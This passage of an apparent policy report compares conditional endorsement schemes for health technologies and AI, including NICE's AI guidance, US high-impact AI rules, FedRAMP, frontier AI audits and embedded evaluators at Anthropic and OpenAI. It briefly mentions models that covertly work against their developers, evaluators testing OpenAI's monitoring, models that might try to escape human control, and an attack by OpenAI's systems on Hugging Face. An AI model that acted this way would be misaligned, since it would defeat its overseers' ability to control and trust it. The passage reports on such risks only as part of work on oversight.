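CaRi-Heart, which uses AI to identify people at increased risk of a heart attack up to ten years ahead, may be an exception. NICE recommended it in December 2026, according to ICT&health's *NHS to deploy AI for earlier detection of heart attack risk* (2026). That recommendation would count as an exit decision only if NICE had previously endorsed the product on condition that the company collected more evidence.

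### Lessons from the NHS AI Award

NICE gave the companies with fracture products two years to produce their evidence, and they may struggle to finish in that time. Between 2020 and 2024 the NHS AI Award gave more than £100 million to AI projects, and independent teams evaluated 13 products in use at several sites. NHS England concluded from the teams' experience that such an evaluation needs at least two years.

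Much of the delay came before anyone collected data. Evaluators had to obtain research approvals and sign contracts with each hospital. They also disagreed with companies and hospitals over who would supply the data and who would anonymise it. Some teams classed their work as a "service evaluation", which does not need national research approval, and then found that hospitals would not release data without that approval. Only four of the 13 projects had interim results when reviewers examined them in early 2023.

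Evaluators also needed several months to record how each hospital worked before it started using the AI. One team planned to spend six months doing this for software that helps doctors choose treatment for stroke patients. Some hospitals already had the software or a competitor's, so it was too late to choose at random which hospitals would get it. In its interim report, the team could not tell whether the software had increased the use of a clot-removal procedure, because use might have been rising across the country anyway. It planned to compare the results with those from similar hospitals without the software.

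A project on chest scans changed even more. The plan was a trial at eight hospitals, four with the AI and four without. Recruitment was slow, and the two hospitals that joined sent fewer images than expected. Clinicians there were not using the AI's output to guide care. The evaluators instead compared the AI's results with past clinical assessments and asked 60 clinicians how they would use it. These methods could test the software's accuracy but not its effect on care.

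Only two of the 13 evaluations were designed as randomised trials. Most of the rest compared results before and after the AI was introduced. NHS England favours such designs partly because companies can keep updating their products during the study. However, updates can make the overall results misleading. Suppose a company replaces its algorithm halfway through and the error rate falls from 10% to 6%. If each version handled half the patients, the study would report an error rate of 8%, which is not the rate for either version. Evaluators could avoid this by recording the version used for each patient and reporting the results separately, though each version would then need enough patients.

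Independent checks were worthwhile because some teams found accuracy that differed from what the company had reported, and identified ways to improve the algorithm. But the evaluators joined after the award's projects had been chosen, so companies had already decided which hospitals to use and how. An endorsement body could avoid this by agreeing the study before any hospital installs the product.

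### Clearance in the United States

The United States has many more cleared products and no equivalent of NICE to assess them. The FDA said in January 2025 that it had authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI. For most of these, the company had to show that its device was substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Companies can often show this by testing accuracy on stored images, without a trial of whether patients fare better.

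Payment decisions do not fill the gap, because Medicare makes too few national coverage decisions for most AI devices ever to get one. A hospital may have to pay for a device from its own budget and judge the evidence itself, and it could judge wrongly. In the British lung cancer trial, for example, a hospital that measured only reporting times would have thought qXR was a success.

### General-purpose models without a fixed purpose

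In the British system, software is likely to count as a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, and NICE's evidence tiers also depend on that purpose. A developer that sells a general-use chatbot can say it has no medical purpose, even if thousands of people ask it about chest pain.

Prescribing shows how quickly a general model could change tiers. An electronic system that only processes prescriptions is in tier A, but it no longer qualifies if it also warns that a drug is unsafe for a particular patient. A general-purpose model could do both on the same day, and also suggest a different drug if a doctor asked. A hospital might buy the model on tier A evidence to draft letters, and later find staff using it for tier C decisions.

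NICE's framework says that a product's intended purpose should take account of how people are likely to use it, and it calls for a new evaluation if added functions change the product's classification. But someone has to notice the change for that evaluation to happen, and a hospital may not know what its staff ask a chatbot.

The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise it on such problems, with recommendations due in late summer 2026. Patients, professionals and companies told the Commission that existing rules fit poorly when a system behaves differently across settings or changes over time, and that they wanted oversight to continue after approval. People were more comfortable with administrative uses than with AI that affects diagnosis, treatment or access to care, which is roughly the line between tier A and tier C. Uncertainty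 about liability for mistakes was also holding back adoption. These responses are good evidence of what people want from regulation, but not of which rules would work.

AI systems that work autonomously would need evidence of how well they perform without a clinician to correct them. In both X-ray cases, NICE assumed that a clinician would check the image, and none of the chest X-ray products was approved to diagnose alone. A study of doctors using AI would provide little evidence about a system that renewed prescriptions by itself or a chatbot that advised a patient at home.

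NICE suggests that hospitals first run AI software in "silent mode". The software processes local patients' data, but staff do not see or act on its output until evaluators have checked its performance. A hospital could repeat this each time a developer replaced a model. It would learn whether the new version made more mistakes than the old one, but not whether patients did better. The method is harder to apply to a consumer chatbot, because nobody routinely records what users would have done without it or what happened to them afterwards.

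## Audits, certificates and government purchasing rules for AI

Outside medicine, the closest things to an endorsement of AI are government purchasing rules, security certificates and audits of AI companies. Most of them assess a company or a service, and only the purchasing rules assess a particular use.

| Scheme | Subject | Judge | Main evidence | Effect of a good result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
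| US rules for high-impact AI | An agency's use of a system | The agency itself | Tests and an impact assessment | The agency may use the system |
| FedRAMP | The security of a cloud service | An outside assessor, then a federal agency | Documents and security tests | Other agencies can reuse the authorisation |
| Frontier AI audits (proposed) | A company's safety and security practices | Private auditors | Non-public company information | Outsiders have more reason to trust the company's claims |
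| Embedded evaluators | Risks from a company's models, and its safeguards | Outside researchers working in its offices | Internal models and records, and some staff interviews | A report, with no formal consequence |
| California's SB 813 (proposed) | A developer's models | Private verifiers chosen by the state | Set by each verifier's approved plan | Protection in some lawsuits |

### Federal rules for high-impact AI

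In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies how to manage their own AI in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The memorandum's strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, such as those used to decide federal benefit claims or diagnose patients. A chatbot that only drafts an agency's letters would not normally count as high-impact, but it would if caseworkers began using it to decide claims.

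Before using a high-impact system, an agency must test it under realistic conditions and complete an impact assessment. The assessment covers the expected benefit, the quality of the data, the effects on privacy and civil rights, and the cost. Someone in the agency who did not work on the system reviews the assessment, and an official formally accepts the risk. Once the system is in use, the agency must monitor it, train staff, provide human oversight and give people a way to appeal. The budget office gave agencies a year, until April 2026, to meet these requirements, and told them to stop using any high-impact system that did not comply.

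An agency can avoid the requirements in several ways. Its chief AI officer can waive one for a particular system if meeting it would increase risk overall or seriously obstruct the agency's work. Small, time-limited pilots are exempt under certain conditions. Officials can also decide that a use does not meet the definition of high-impact.

Agencies must report waivers to the budget office and publish a summary with reasons. A short list of waivers would be weak evidence of compliance, because an agency could shorten the list by classifying fewer uses as high-impact. To judge compliance, an outsider would need to know how the agency classified its systems and what the tests found.

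These rules resemble endorsement because the agency judges a specific use in a specific setting and is independent of any outside developer. But the agency is also the customer, and may already have promised savings from the system. Like a developer under the EU's high-risk rules, it does not have to compare the system with the staff who do the work now. One agency's assessment also does not bind another, so two benefits offices could buy the same product and reach opposite conclusions about it.

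### FedRAMP's security authorisation

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) sets security requirements for cloud services that hold federal data. In its traditional process, the provider documents its security controls and pays an accredited outside assessor to test them. A federal agency then decides whether to authorise the service, and other agencies can reuse the security assessment. FedRAMP has three main levels, low, moderate and high, based on how much damage a security failure would do.

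FedRAMP's authorisation tiers concern the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data. In 2025 FedRAMP began to prioritise AI services that federal workers could use routinely. A chatbot authorised at the highest tier could still misread a claimant's income and wrongly refuse a benefit. The authorisation would give the agency good reason to trust the service with the claimant's records, but it would not show whether the service decided the claim correctly.

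The way FedRAMP divides work is more useful for endorsement than its subject, cloud security. Assessors gather the evidence and officials make the decision. The Federation of American Scientists cites this arrangement as a model for its proposed changes to the government's review of frontier models. But cloud providers pay FedRAMP's assessors, and the federation's proposal would avoid that dependence.

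### What an assurance level measures

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes the most detailed plan for auditing AI companies. Independent auditors would see confidential information, check whether developers' safety and security claims are true, and compare their practices with agreed standards. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

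The plan has four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and can mainly comment on a particular system. At the higher levels, they take less on trust and examine the whole company, including how it uses AI internally and makes safety decisions. At the highest level, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

Suppose a developer claims that its model refuses to help with cyberattacks. At a low level of assurance, an auditor might test a copy that the developer supplies and accept its word that customers get the same model. At a higher level, the auditor might also examine training records, interview staff and check how the developer responded to past failures. To reach the highest level, the auditor would need a way to prove that the developer had not substituted a safer model for the test.

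Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline for all frontier AI. They want the leading companies to reach the second level soon. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible, so no auditor can currently rule out determined deception.

An assurance level describes how confident readers can be in an audit, whereas NICE's evidence tiers set how much evidence a product needs for a given level of risk. Auditors could do a very thorough audit, with a high assurance level, and conclude that a company's practices are poor. The company could then advertise the level and leave out the conclusion, much as some German app makers called their products clinically confirmed while they were still being tested.

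The plan deals with outdated findings, which the health schemes handle badly. Auditors would state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse automatically when an important assumption stopped being true. For example, if a developer replaced the version of a model that an auditor had tested, the old result would expire without anyone having to reopen the case.

Brundage and colleagues also recommend that governments require audits when they buy AI, with stronger requirements in fields such as health and defence. Audits would then directly affect sales. They would not replace an assessment of the specific use, since a well-run company can sell a model that is bad at checking prescriptions. The paper's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all now evaluate AI companies from the inside and would benefit from wider demand for audits.

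### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun. The six METR staff have company equipment and similar access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require them to redact certain categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into those categories.

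In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

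A committee of the British Parliament then asked for the full report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the missing information could help other AI developers, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. A confidential copy is a reasonable compromise. NICE's committees routinely see prices that the public cannot, and a public body could also examine an AI company's secrets and publish only its judgement.

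METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. After reviewing an earlier risk report in May, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. METR's reviews can therefore have an effect, but only if the company chooses to act on them.

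Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to resident bank examiners. Gyges rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), arguing that METR is too small, is not independent, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. But it has also disagreed publicly with Anthropic, which is evidence that it does not simply approve what it is shown. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because a bank cannot end its supervision by asking the examiners to leave.

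### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's Sam Altman had also promised "employee-like access" in September. The programme that the company announced on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, is narrower and involves four organisations:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, has a team of six at OpenAI for four months.
- METR is examining misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. It also plans to test OpenAI's monitoring.
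- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is reviewing OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception, over six weeks from early December.
- Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, is helping to monitor and correct training.

Goodfire's role is the least like an audit. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and he thinks it resembles an ordinary contract.

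OpenAI can ask the assessors to redact confidential information or delay publication. Apollo says that OpenAI cannot request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Neither Apollo nor Transluce says that OpenAI has a general veto over its conclusions, but narrower rules could keep particular findings secret. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish results about such models. OpenAI also approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant any further access they request.

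There are some protections. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, will publish which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement. Disclosing refusals and limits at least lets readers know that something is missing.

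In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

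All this access is aimed at dangers inside the company. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that testing only the finished model is too late, because a model could cause serious harm during training or internal use. That is a good reason to look earlier in development, but a hospital needs someone to test the product it will install, including the software around the model. Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer of the AI company Hugging Face, said in October that a weaker model with better surrounding software can outperform a stronger one.

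Methods for auditing AI are also immature. Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature because companies do not make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify. There is no agreed way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Error rates on benefit claims or prescriptions are much easier to define, so an endorsement body could start with those before the science of catastrophic risk is settled.

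### Private verifiers in California

California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have had the state's attorney general choose private organisations to certify AI developers' models. Each organisation would have followed its own approved plan. A developer with a certificate would have gained some protection in lawsuits over personal injury or property damage.

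Supporters of this approach hope competing verifiers would adapt to new technology faster than a government agency. But verifiers that depend on developers for business could compete by being lenient. The attorney general could have withdrawn a verifier's status, though probably only after noticing a pattern of bad certificates. In 2025, the legislature passed SB 53 instead of the bill, and SB 53 gives developers no such protection.

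### Why certified websites were less trustworthy

Certificates on the early web show how a voluntary scheme can mislead people. The company TRUSTe sold websites a seal to show that they respected visitors' privacy. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011), Benjamin Edelman compared sites with and without the seal. He used data from SiteAdvisor, an automated service that signed up to websites with new email addresses to see how much spam arrived, and checked downloads for unwanted software.

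Certified sites were more than twice as likely as other sites to be untrustworthy (5.4% versus 2.5%), according to figures Edelman first released in 2006. The difference remained when he looked only at more complex commercial sites. The seal concerned privacy, whereas SiteAdvisor also measured other bad behaviour, so a site could keep its privacy promises and still fail. But visitors were unlikely to assume that the seal covered only privacy.

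A selection effect explains this. A dubious site has much more to gain from a seal than a well-known shop that customers already trust. If the certifier checks very little, the dubious site also gets the seal.

Suppose 250 of 10,000 websites, or 2.5%, are dishonest. If 10% of the honest sites and 22% of the dishonest ones apply, and the certifier accepts everyone, 975 honest and 55 dishonest sites are certified. About 5.3% of certified sites are dishonest. If the certifier rejects 80% of the dishonest applicants and none of the honest ones, only 11 dishonest sites are certified, or 1.1% of the total certified. In this example, the certifier must reject about 55% of dishonest applicants just to make certified sites as trustworthy as uncertified ones.

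TRUSTe's seal did harm because its checks were too weak for the applicants it attracted. Edelman found that BBBOnline, a competing scheme with somewhat stricter requirements, picked out better sites. Repeating the checks also matters. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission accused TRUSTe of skipping more than 1,000 of the annual checks it had promised, and the company settled.

### Which AI schemes could have the same problem

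SB 813's design was the most likely to attract risky developers, because protection from lawsuits is worth most to a developer that expects to be sued, just as the privacy seal was worth most to a site that people had reason to doubt. If that developer could also have chosen the most lenient verifier, certified models might have been riskier than uncertified ones. The attorney general's office could have prevented this by supervising the verifiers strictly, so the result would have depended more on that office than on the certificate.

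Voluntary audits at the first assurance level would face the same danger, especially if companies choose and pay their auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms to stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor, and a body to oversee the auditors. Under the White House accord, each company hires its own external auditor, and the published terms include neither protection.

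Embedded evaluation is less exposed to this problem because the evaluators publish their findings, including unwelcome ones, and do not award a seal. Companies still choose whether to take part, and a company under criticism has more reason to do so. Altman made his promise after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's systems on Hugging Face. Companies can also influence the results by choosing what evaluators see. In the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could each have withdrawn partway through for any reason. Requiring evaluators to name any company that withdraws would discourage companies from leaving before a bad result.

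FedRAMP is better protected because honest and careless cloud providers alike generally need its authorisation to handle federal data, and they must pass detailed tests to get it. Its main weakness is that the provider pays the assessor.

The high-impact rules are compulsory, so agencies cannot choose whether to take part. The exceptions can still produce a selection effect, because an agency with a doubtful system has the most reason to call it a pilot, seek a waiver or decide that the use is not high-impact. The systems left on the compliant list would then look better than the agency's AI as a whole. This would mislead the public as much as the TRUSTe seal did, though in the opposite way, since that seal made the worst sites look better.

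## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The tables below compare the main schemes described so far. Accelerated approval gives a company permission to sell a drug, while the other schemes control payment, price or use.

| Scheme | Question | Who decides | What the decision controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple sclerosis drugs, UK | Do the drugs work well enough to cost no more than £36,000 per QALY? | The scheme's committee | The price the NHS pays |
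| First Cancer Drugs Fund | No clear criteria | The NHS | Whether the NHS pays |
| Reformed Cancer Drugs Fund | Is the drug cost-effective? | NICE | Whether the NHS pays |
| Emphysema surgery trial, US | Which patients does the operation help? | Medicare | Whether Medicare pays |
| Medicare's evidence conditions | Is the treatment reasonable and necessary for Medicare's patients? | CMS | Whether Medicare pays |
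| German health apps | Does the app have a positive care effect? | BfArM | Whether insurers pay |
| Accelerated approval, US | Is the surrogate reasonably likely to predict a real benefit? | FDA | Whether the company may sell the drug |
| AI for fractures, NHS | Is the software good enough to use while companies gather evidence? | NICE | What NICE recommends to hospitals |
| High-impact AI, US agencies | Is the risk acceptable? | The agency that wants the system | The agency's own use |

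The schemes differ most in how they obtain the missing evidence and what happens without it.

| Scheme | Who pays for evidence | Deadline | If evidence is missing or in doubt | How often the answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple sclerosis drugs, UK | Health department and four companies | Review every two years | Old price continues | Never under the scheme's formula; companies cut prices for NICE's 2018 review |
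| First Cancer Drugs Fund | Nobody | None | NHS keeps paying | Removals followed no clear criteria |
| Reformed Cancer Drugs Fund | Mainly companies; hospitals report data | Normally 24 months | NICE decides anyway | 3 of the first 24 drugs failed |
| Emphysema surgery trial, US | Public bodies | End of the trial | No payment outside the trial | Once: Medicare began to pay for the kinds of patients who had benefited |
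| Medicare's evidence conditions | Varies | None | Restriction continues | 6 of 27 by 2022: four conditions lifted, two decisions revoked |
| German health apps | The maker | 12 months, 24 at most | BfArM removes the app | 16 of 50 removed |
| Accelerated approval, US | The company | A planned date, often missed | Drug stays on sale unless the FDA acts | 10 of 46 older cancer approvals withdrawn |
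| AI for fractures, NHS | The companies | Two years | NICE may withdraw its guidance | No exit decision yet |
| High-impact AI, US agencies | The agency | April 2026 | Agency must stop using the system or waive the rule | Not known |

### Making use depend on a study

Evidence arrived most reliably when use, or payment for it, depended on a well-designed study, as happened with the emphysema trial and the studies of German health apps.

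Home oxygen for cluster headache, which nobody studied, shows that this is not enough. The results of Medicare's other programmes are mixed. Janda, Moneer and colleagues (2025), in *Research Derived From Medicare’s Coverage With Evidence Development Program*, counted 116 studies that CMS had approved for 26 products and services. By July 2023, researchers had completed 32 studies and ended 14 early, and 57 studies had reported some results. More results should follow, since many studies were still running, but 11 of the 32 completed studies had not led to a research article. Heart medicine accounted for 59% of the studies and 82% of the 556 resulting articles, probably because it has manufacturers and specialist societies with a reason to run studies.

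Researchers can also gather evidence when use does not depend on a study. Most of the new evidence on drugs in the reformed Cancer Drugs Fund came from trials the companies were running mainly for regulators.

A study also has to address the assessor's doubts. *An Analysis of Uncertainties and Data Collection Agreements* (Trigg, Barnish and colleagues, 2023) examined the agreements for 39 entries to the reformed fund between 2016 and 2020, for which NICE's committees had identified 108 key uncertainties. Only 17 of the 39 agreements planned to collect data on every uncertainty about the drug. The most common uncertainty, 48 of the 108, was how long patients would live, which a few years of data collection can do little to settle. Many of the German app trials also fell short, because they used waiting-list controls.

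### Registries without a comparison group

A registry that records only treated patients can rarely settle whether a product works. Medicare's registries for heart valves and Alzheimer's drugs both have this limit.

NICE refused the blood cancer drug ibrutinib after giving more weight to NHS data than to the company's trials, but neither source had a control group. The NHS data gave a better picture of how long treated patients lived, but not of how much of that survival was due to the drug. The multiple sclerosis scheme did estimate the effect of treatment, but only by using outside records of untreated patients.

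Some questions can be answered without an untreated group. In 2013 NHS England began funding MitraClip, a device that repairs a leaking heart valve, and set up a registry of patients who received it. *Coverage with evidence development for medical devices in Europe* (Drummond, Federici and colleagues, 2022) reports that the registry measured how often doctors implanted the device successfully, what complications followed and how much the valve leaked over time. A registry of AI systems could record how often a system fails, how often staff override it and whether either rate changes after an update. It would not show whether the system was better than the staff it replaced.

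### Withdrawing a product that people already use

Assessors rarely withdraw a product once it is in routine use. In another review, *Coverage With Evidence Development*, Muñoz, Arias and colleagues report that NICE had reconsidered 39 drugs from the reformed Cancer Drugs Fund by January 2025. NICE recommended 34 for long-term funding and refused two. Two others left the fund because their makers supplied no evidence, and one lost its licence.

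Medical devices show a similar pattern. In *Coverage with evidence development schemes for medical devices in Europe*, Federici, Reckers-Droog and colleagues (2021) identified 78 recent schemes in seven countries. They could find the final decision for only 24, and in 22 of those the payer confirmed coverage or extended the conditional period. They asked officials to rate 13 difficulties from 0 to 5. Officials from countries with such schemes rated withdrawal 3.0 on average, their joint highest score, and those from countries without them rated it 4.5.

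Good selection may explain part of this, as it probably does for the Cancer Drugs Fund. But the threat of withdrawal has also been weak. Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2012) wrote in *Informing a decision framework* that NICE had no credible way to make companies do the research it recommended. People considered it unethical to take a treatment away from patients merely because its maker had not finished a study, so the company would keep its sales whether or not it did the research.

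Germany's health apps are an exception, partly because they are removed by default. The FDA's withdrawals of cancer approvals also show that confirmation rates need not be high.

The Netherlands tries to settle in advance how coverage will end. Versteeg, Stam and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage with evidence development for medicines with insufficient evidence of clinical benefit*, describe a Dutch scheme in which the company, researchers, health professionals and patients' representatives sign an agreement before coverage begins. The agreement includes an exit strategy and a plan for ending payment. By April 2025 two cancer drugs had moved to regular coverage after 22 months, and two other medicines had left early, one because it lost its European licence and the other because its maker stopped producing it. Neither case shows whether the Dutch authorities would enforce an exit plan against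 a medicine still on sale.

### Funders, deadlines and penalties

An evidence requirement tends to stall if it has no funder or no deadline. The requirement for home oxygen had neither. Medicare's condition on heart valves had a registry and willing sponsors but no deadline, and it lasted 14 years for patients with symptoms.

The defibrillator registry suggests that a strong commercial motive can keep data coming in without a deadline, but such a motive does not ensure that anyone makes a decision. The Cancer Drugs Fund routinely overran its two-year deadline, so a deadline does not ensure that evidence arrives on time. Germany gets more decisions because its final deadline carries a consequence.

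The choice of funder also affects how many products an assessor can study. In France, manufacturers pay for studies of devices that are already on the list for reimbursement. Drummond and colleagues report that about 15% of all devices assessed for that list had such a scheme. England and Germany, where public bodies paid, ran only five and ten device schemes over five years. Public funding makes it easier to give the work to independent researchers, so the choice of funder involves a trade-off between independence and the number of studies.

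Payers can also penalise a company without taking its product away from patients. According to Muñoz and colleagues, Italy withholds the last instalment for some drugs until the company delivers the evidence. Germany can cut a drug's price if the company misses its deadline for evidence. An endorsement body for AI could use similar terms in purchasing contracts. A financial penalty would be a poor remedy if the evidence showed the product was harmful, because people would still be using it.

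### A rule for choosing between research-only use and use with research

When a product is promising but unproven, an assessor can limit it to research or, as in a conditional endorsement, allow general use while research continues. *A Comprehensive Algorithm for Approval of Health Technologies* (Claxton, Palmer and colleagues, 2016) sets out a rule of seven questions for making this choice.

The first consideration is the expected net health benefit, which is the health gained minus the health displaced. Unconditional approval requires a positive result, but a positive result is not enough. If the result is negative but uncertain, research may still be worthwhile. In rare cases even general use can be justified despite a negative estimate, because some evidence, such as the rate of a rare side effect, may be available only once many people use the product.

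The value of further information is the expected result of choosing with it, minus the expected result of the best choice without it. If no plausible finding would change the decision, the information has no value for that decision. The assessor then compares the information's value with the cost of the study. Economists can calculate the value of removing all uncertainty, of removing uncertainty about one factor, or of running a study of a particular size. Real studies are worth less than perfect information because they leave some doubt.

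The assessor must also judge whether the research can continue once the product is in general use. A registry usually can, but a randomised trial may struggle to recruit, and doctors may think it wrong to withhold the product. Companies also have less reason to pay for research once they have approval. If general use would prevent a valuable study, the assessor has to weigh the benefit to people now against the benefit to those who would use the product after the study.

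Finally, general use may lead to losses that nobody can recover if the decision changes. A hospital cannot get back the full cost of equipment that it bought to last ten years but used for only two. With an AI system, an organisation could lose what it spent on installation and retraining, as well as experienced staff. The risk of such losses favours research-only use even when the research could continue alongside general use, because restricting use to research can avoid most of them until the answer is known.

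The rule also accounts for changes likely to happen anyway. If a much better product will arrive before the study ends, the results may have little value. A price cut can make general use acceptable sooner, but Claxton and colleagues note that research-only use may be right even for a free product if it might be ineffective or harmful. This matters for chatbots, which often cost users little or nothing.

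Drummond and colleagues found that most European countries with device schemes did not formally compare the costs and benefits of the available choices. National programmes tended to choose either research-only use or general use with research and apply it to everything, instead of deciding case by case. One reason is that a full calculation requires an economic model, and among the seven countries only England, the Netherlands and Belgium had developed such models to inform decisions on devices. Without one, a simple calculation can still show which assumptions matter.

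### A worked example

Suppose a product has a 60% chance of being better than current practice and a 40% chance of being worse. General use would gain 10 units of benefit a year if the product is better and lose 8 if it is worse. The units could be QALYs or any other measure that counts gains and losses on the same scale. The product would be in use for ten years, and a study that correctly determines which is true takes two years. The example ignores the cost of the study and treats a unit ten years from now as equal to a unit today.

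General use without research has an expected gain of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8 units a year, or 28 units over ten years. Rejecting the product would yield nothing, so an assessor with only these two choices would approve it.

Under research-only use, 10% of the eventual number of people use the product during the two-year study, so the expected gain in that period is 2 × 0.1 × 2.8 = 0.56 units. The assessor then knows whether the product is better or worse. If it is better, eight years of general use yield 80 units. If it is worse, the assessor rejects it and there is no further loss. The expected gain after the study is 0.6 × 80 = 48 units, which brings the total to 48.56 units.

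Under general use with research, the first two years yield 2 × 2.8 = 5.6 units. Let q be the chance that researchers finish the study and the assessor acts on it. If both happen, the remaining eight years yield 48 units, as before. Otherwise general use continues, and those years yield 8 × 2.8 = 22.4 units. The expected total is 5.6 + 48q + 22.4(1 − q) = 28 + 25.6q units.

General use with research is better than research-only use if 28 + 25.6q is more than 48.56, which requires q, the chance of follow-through, to be above 20.56 ÷ 25.6, or about 0.80. If the chance is 50%, general use with research yields 40.8 units, almost 8 fewer than research-only use. If follow-through is certain, it yields 53.6, about 5 more.

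The threshold is high in this example because waiting loses little compared with what a study can save. Research-only use gives up 90% of the expected benefit for two years, which is 5.04 units. A study that leads to action saves an expected 25.6 units, because it avoids a 40% chance of losing 8 units a year for eight years.

A finished study changes the result only if the product is worse, because a better product stays in general use with or without the study. So q is really the chance that the assessor discovers a bad product and withdraws it, the step the health schemes found hardest.

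Nobody has measured q for these schemes, and it can't be calculated from a withdrawal rate alone. Three (12.5%) of the first 24 drugs to leave the reformed Cancer Drugs Fund failed. Assuming NICE refused no good drugs, it caught about 31% of the poor choices if 40% of the drugs were poor choices, and about 83% if 15% were. The same record is therefore consistent with a q well below the threshold in this example or slightly above it.

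### How the answer changes

The choice depends heavily on the evidence available at the start. Suppose the chance that the product is better rises from 60% to 80%. The expected gain becomes 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 8 = 6.4 units a year, so general use without research yields 64 units. Research-only use yields 2 × 0.1 × 6.4 = 1.28 units during the study and 0.8 × 80 = 64 afterwards, or 65.28 in total. General use with research yields 64 + 12.8q, because the study now has only a 20% chance of preventing a loss. General use with research is therefore better than research-only use if q is above 0.10.

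This calculation supports asking for more evidence before a conditional endorsement than before research-only use. A weak exit process is less harmful when the early evidence is good. The next table repeats this result and shows the effect of changing three other assumptions, one at a time.

| Change to the example | General use without research | Research-only use | General use with research | q needed to beat research-only use |
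|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 48.56 | 28 + 25.6q | 0.80 |
| 80% chance that the product is better | 64 | 65.28 | 64 + 12.8q | 0.10 |
| General use has an unrecoverable starting cost of 5 units | 23 | 45.56 | 23 + 25.6q | 0.88 |
| Research-only study has a 75% chance of success | 28 | 37.12 | 28 + 25.6q | 0.36 |
| Product is in use for three years, not ten | 8.4 | 6.56 | 8.4 + 3.2q | Any |

If the starting cost can't be recovered, an assessor who allows general use pays all 5 units at once. An assessor who allows only research use pays them only if the study shows a benefit, so the expected cost is 3 units.

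The original example also overstates the value of research-only use by assuming that the study always produces an answer, which Medicare's experience shows is unrealistic. The fourth row assumes a 25% chance that the study never produces one, in which case only 10% of people ever get the product. If the chance of getting an answer falls below about 55%, research-only use becomes worse than general use without any research. An assessor should therefore secure funding for the study before restricting a product, or the restriction may do more harm than the mistake it is meant to prevent.

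The last row is the most troubling for frontier AI. If developers replace a model after three years, a two-year study leaves only one year in which to use the answer, and research-only use yields less than general use without research. In this example, research-only use is worth the wait only if the answer stays useful for more than about three and a half years from the start of the study. Assessors could shorten the study, or they could make most of its findings carry over to the next version by measuring the error rate of current practice once and testing each new version against it. But if a new version behaves differently when staff or patients use it, assessors would have to repeat part of the study.

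## An endorsement scheme worked through for one use

Before renewing a prescription for a long-term medicine, a clinician normally checks that the drug and dose are still right. A general-purpose model could do the check and renew the prescription without a clinician reviewing each case. The stakes are high because a mistake could leave someone without a medicine they need or on one that has become dangerous. Utah began a pilot of AI renewals in January 2026, and this section starts with its terms and early results. The endorsement scheme that follows is an illustration, not an existing proposal.

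### The Utah pilots

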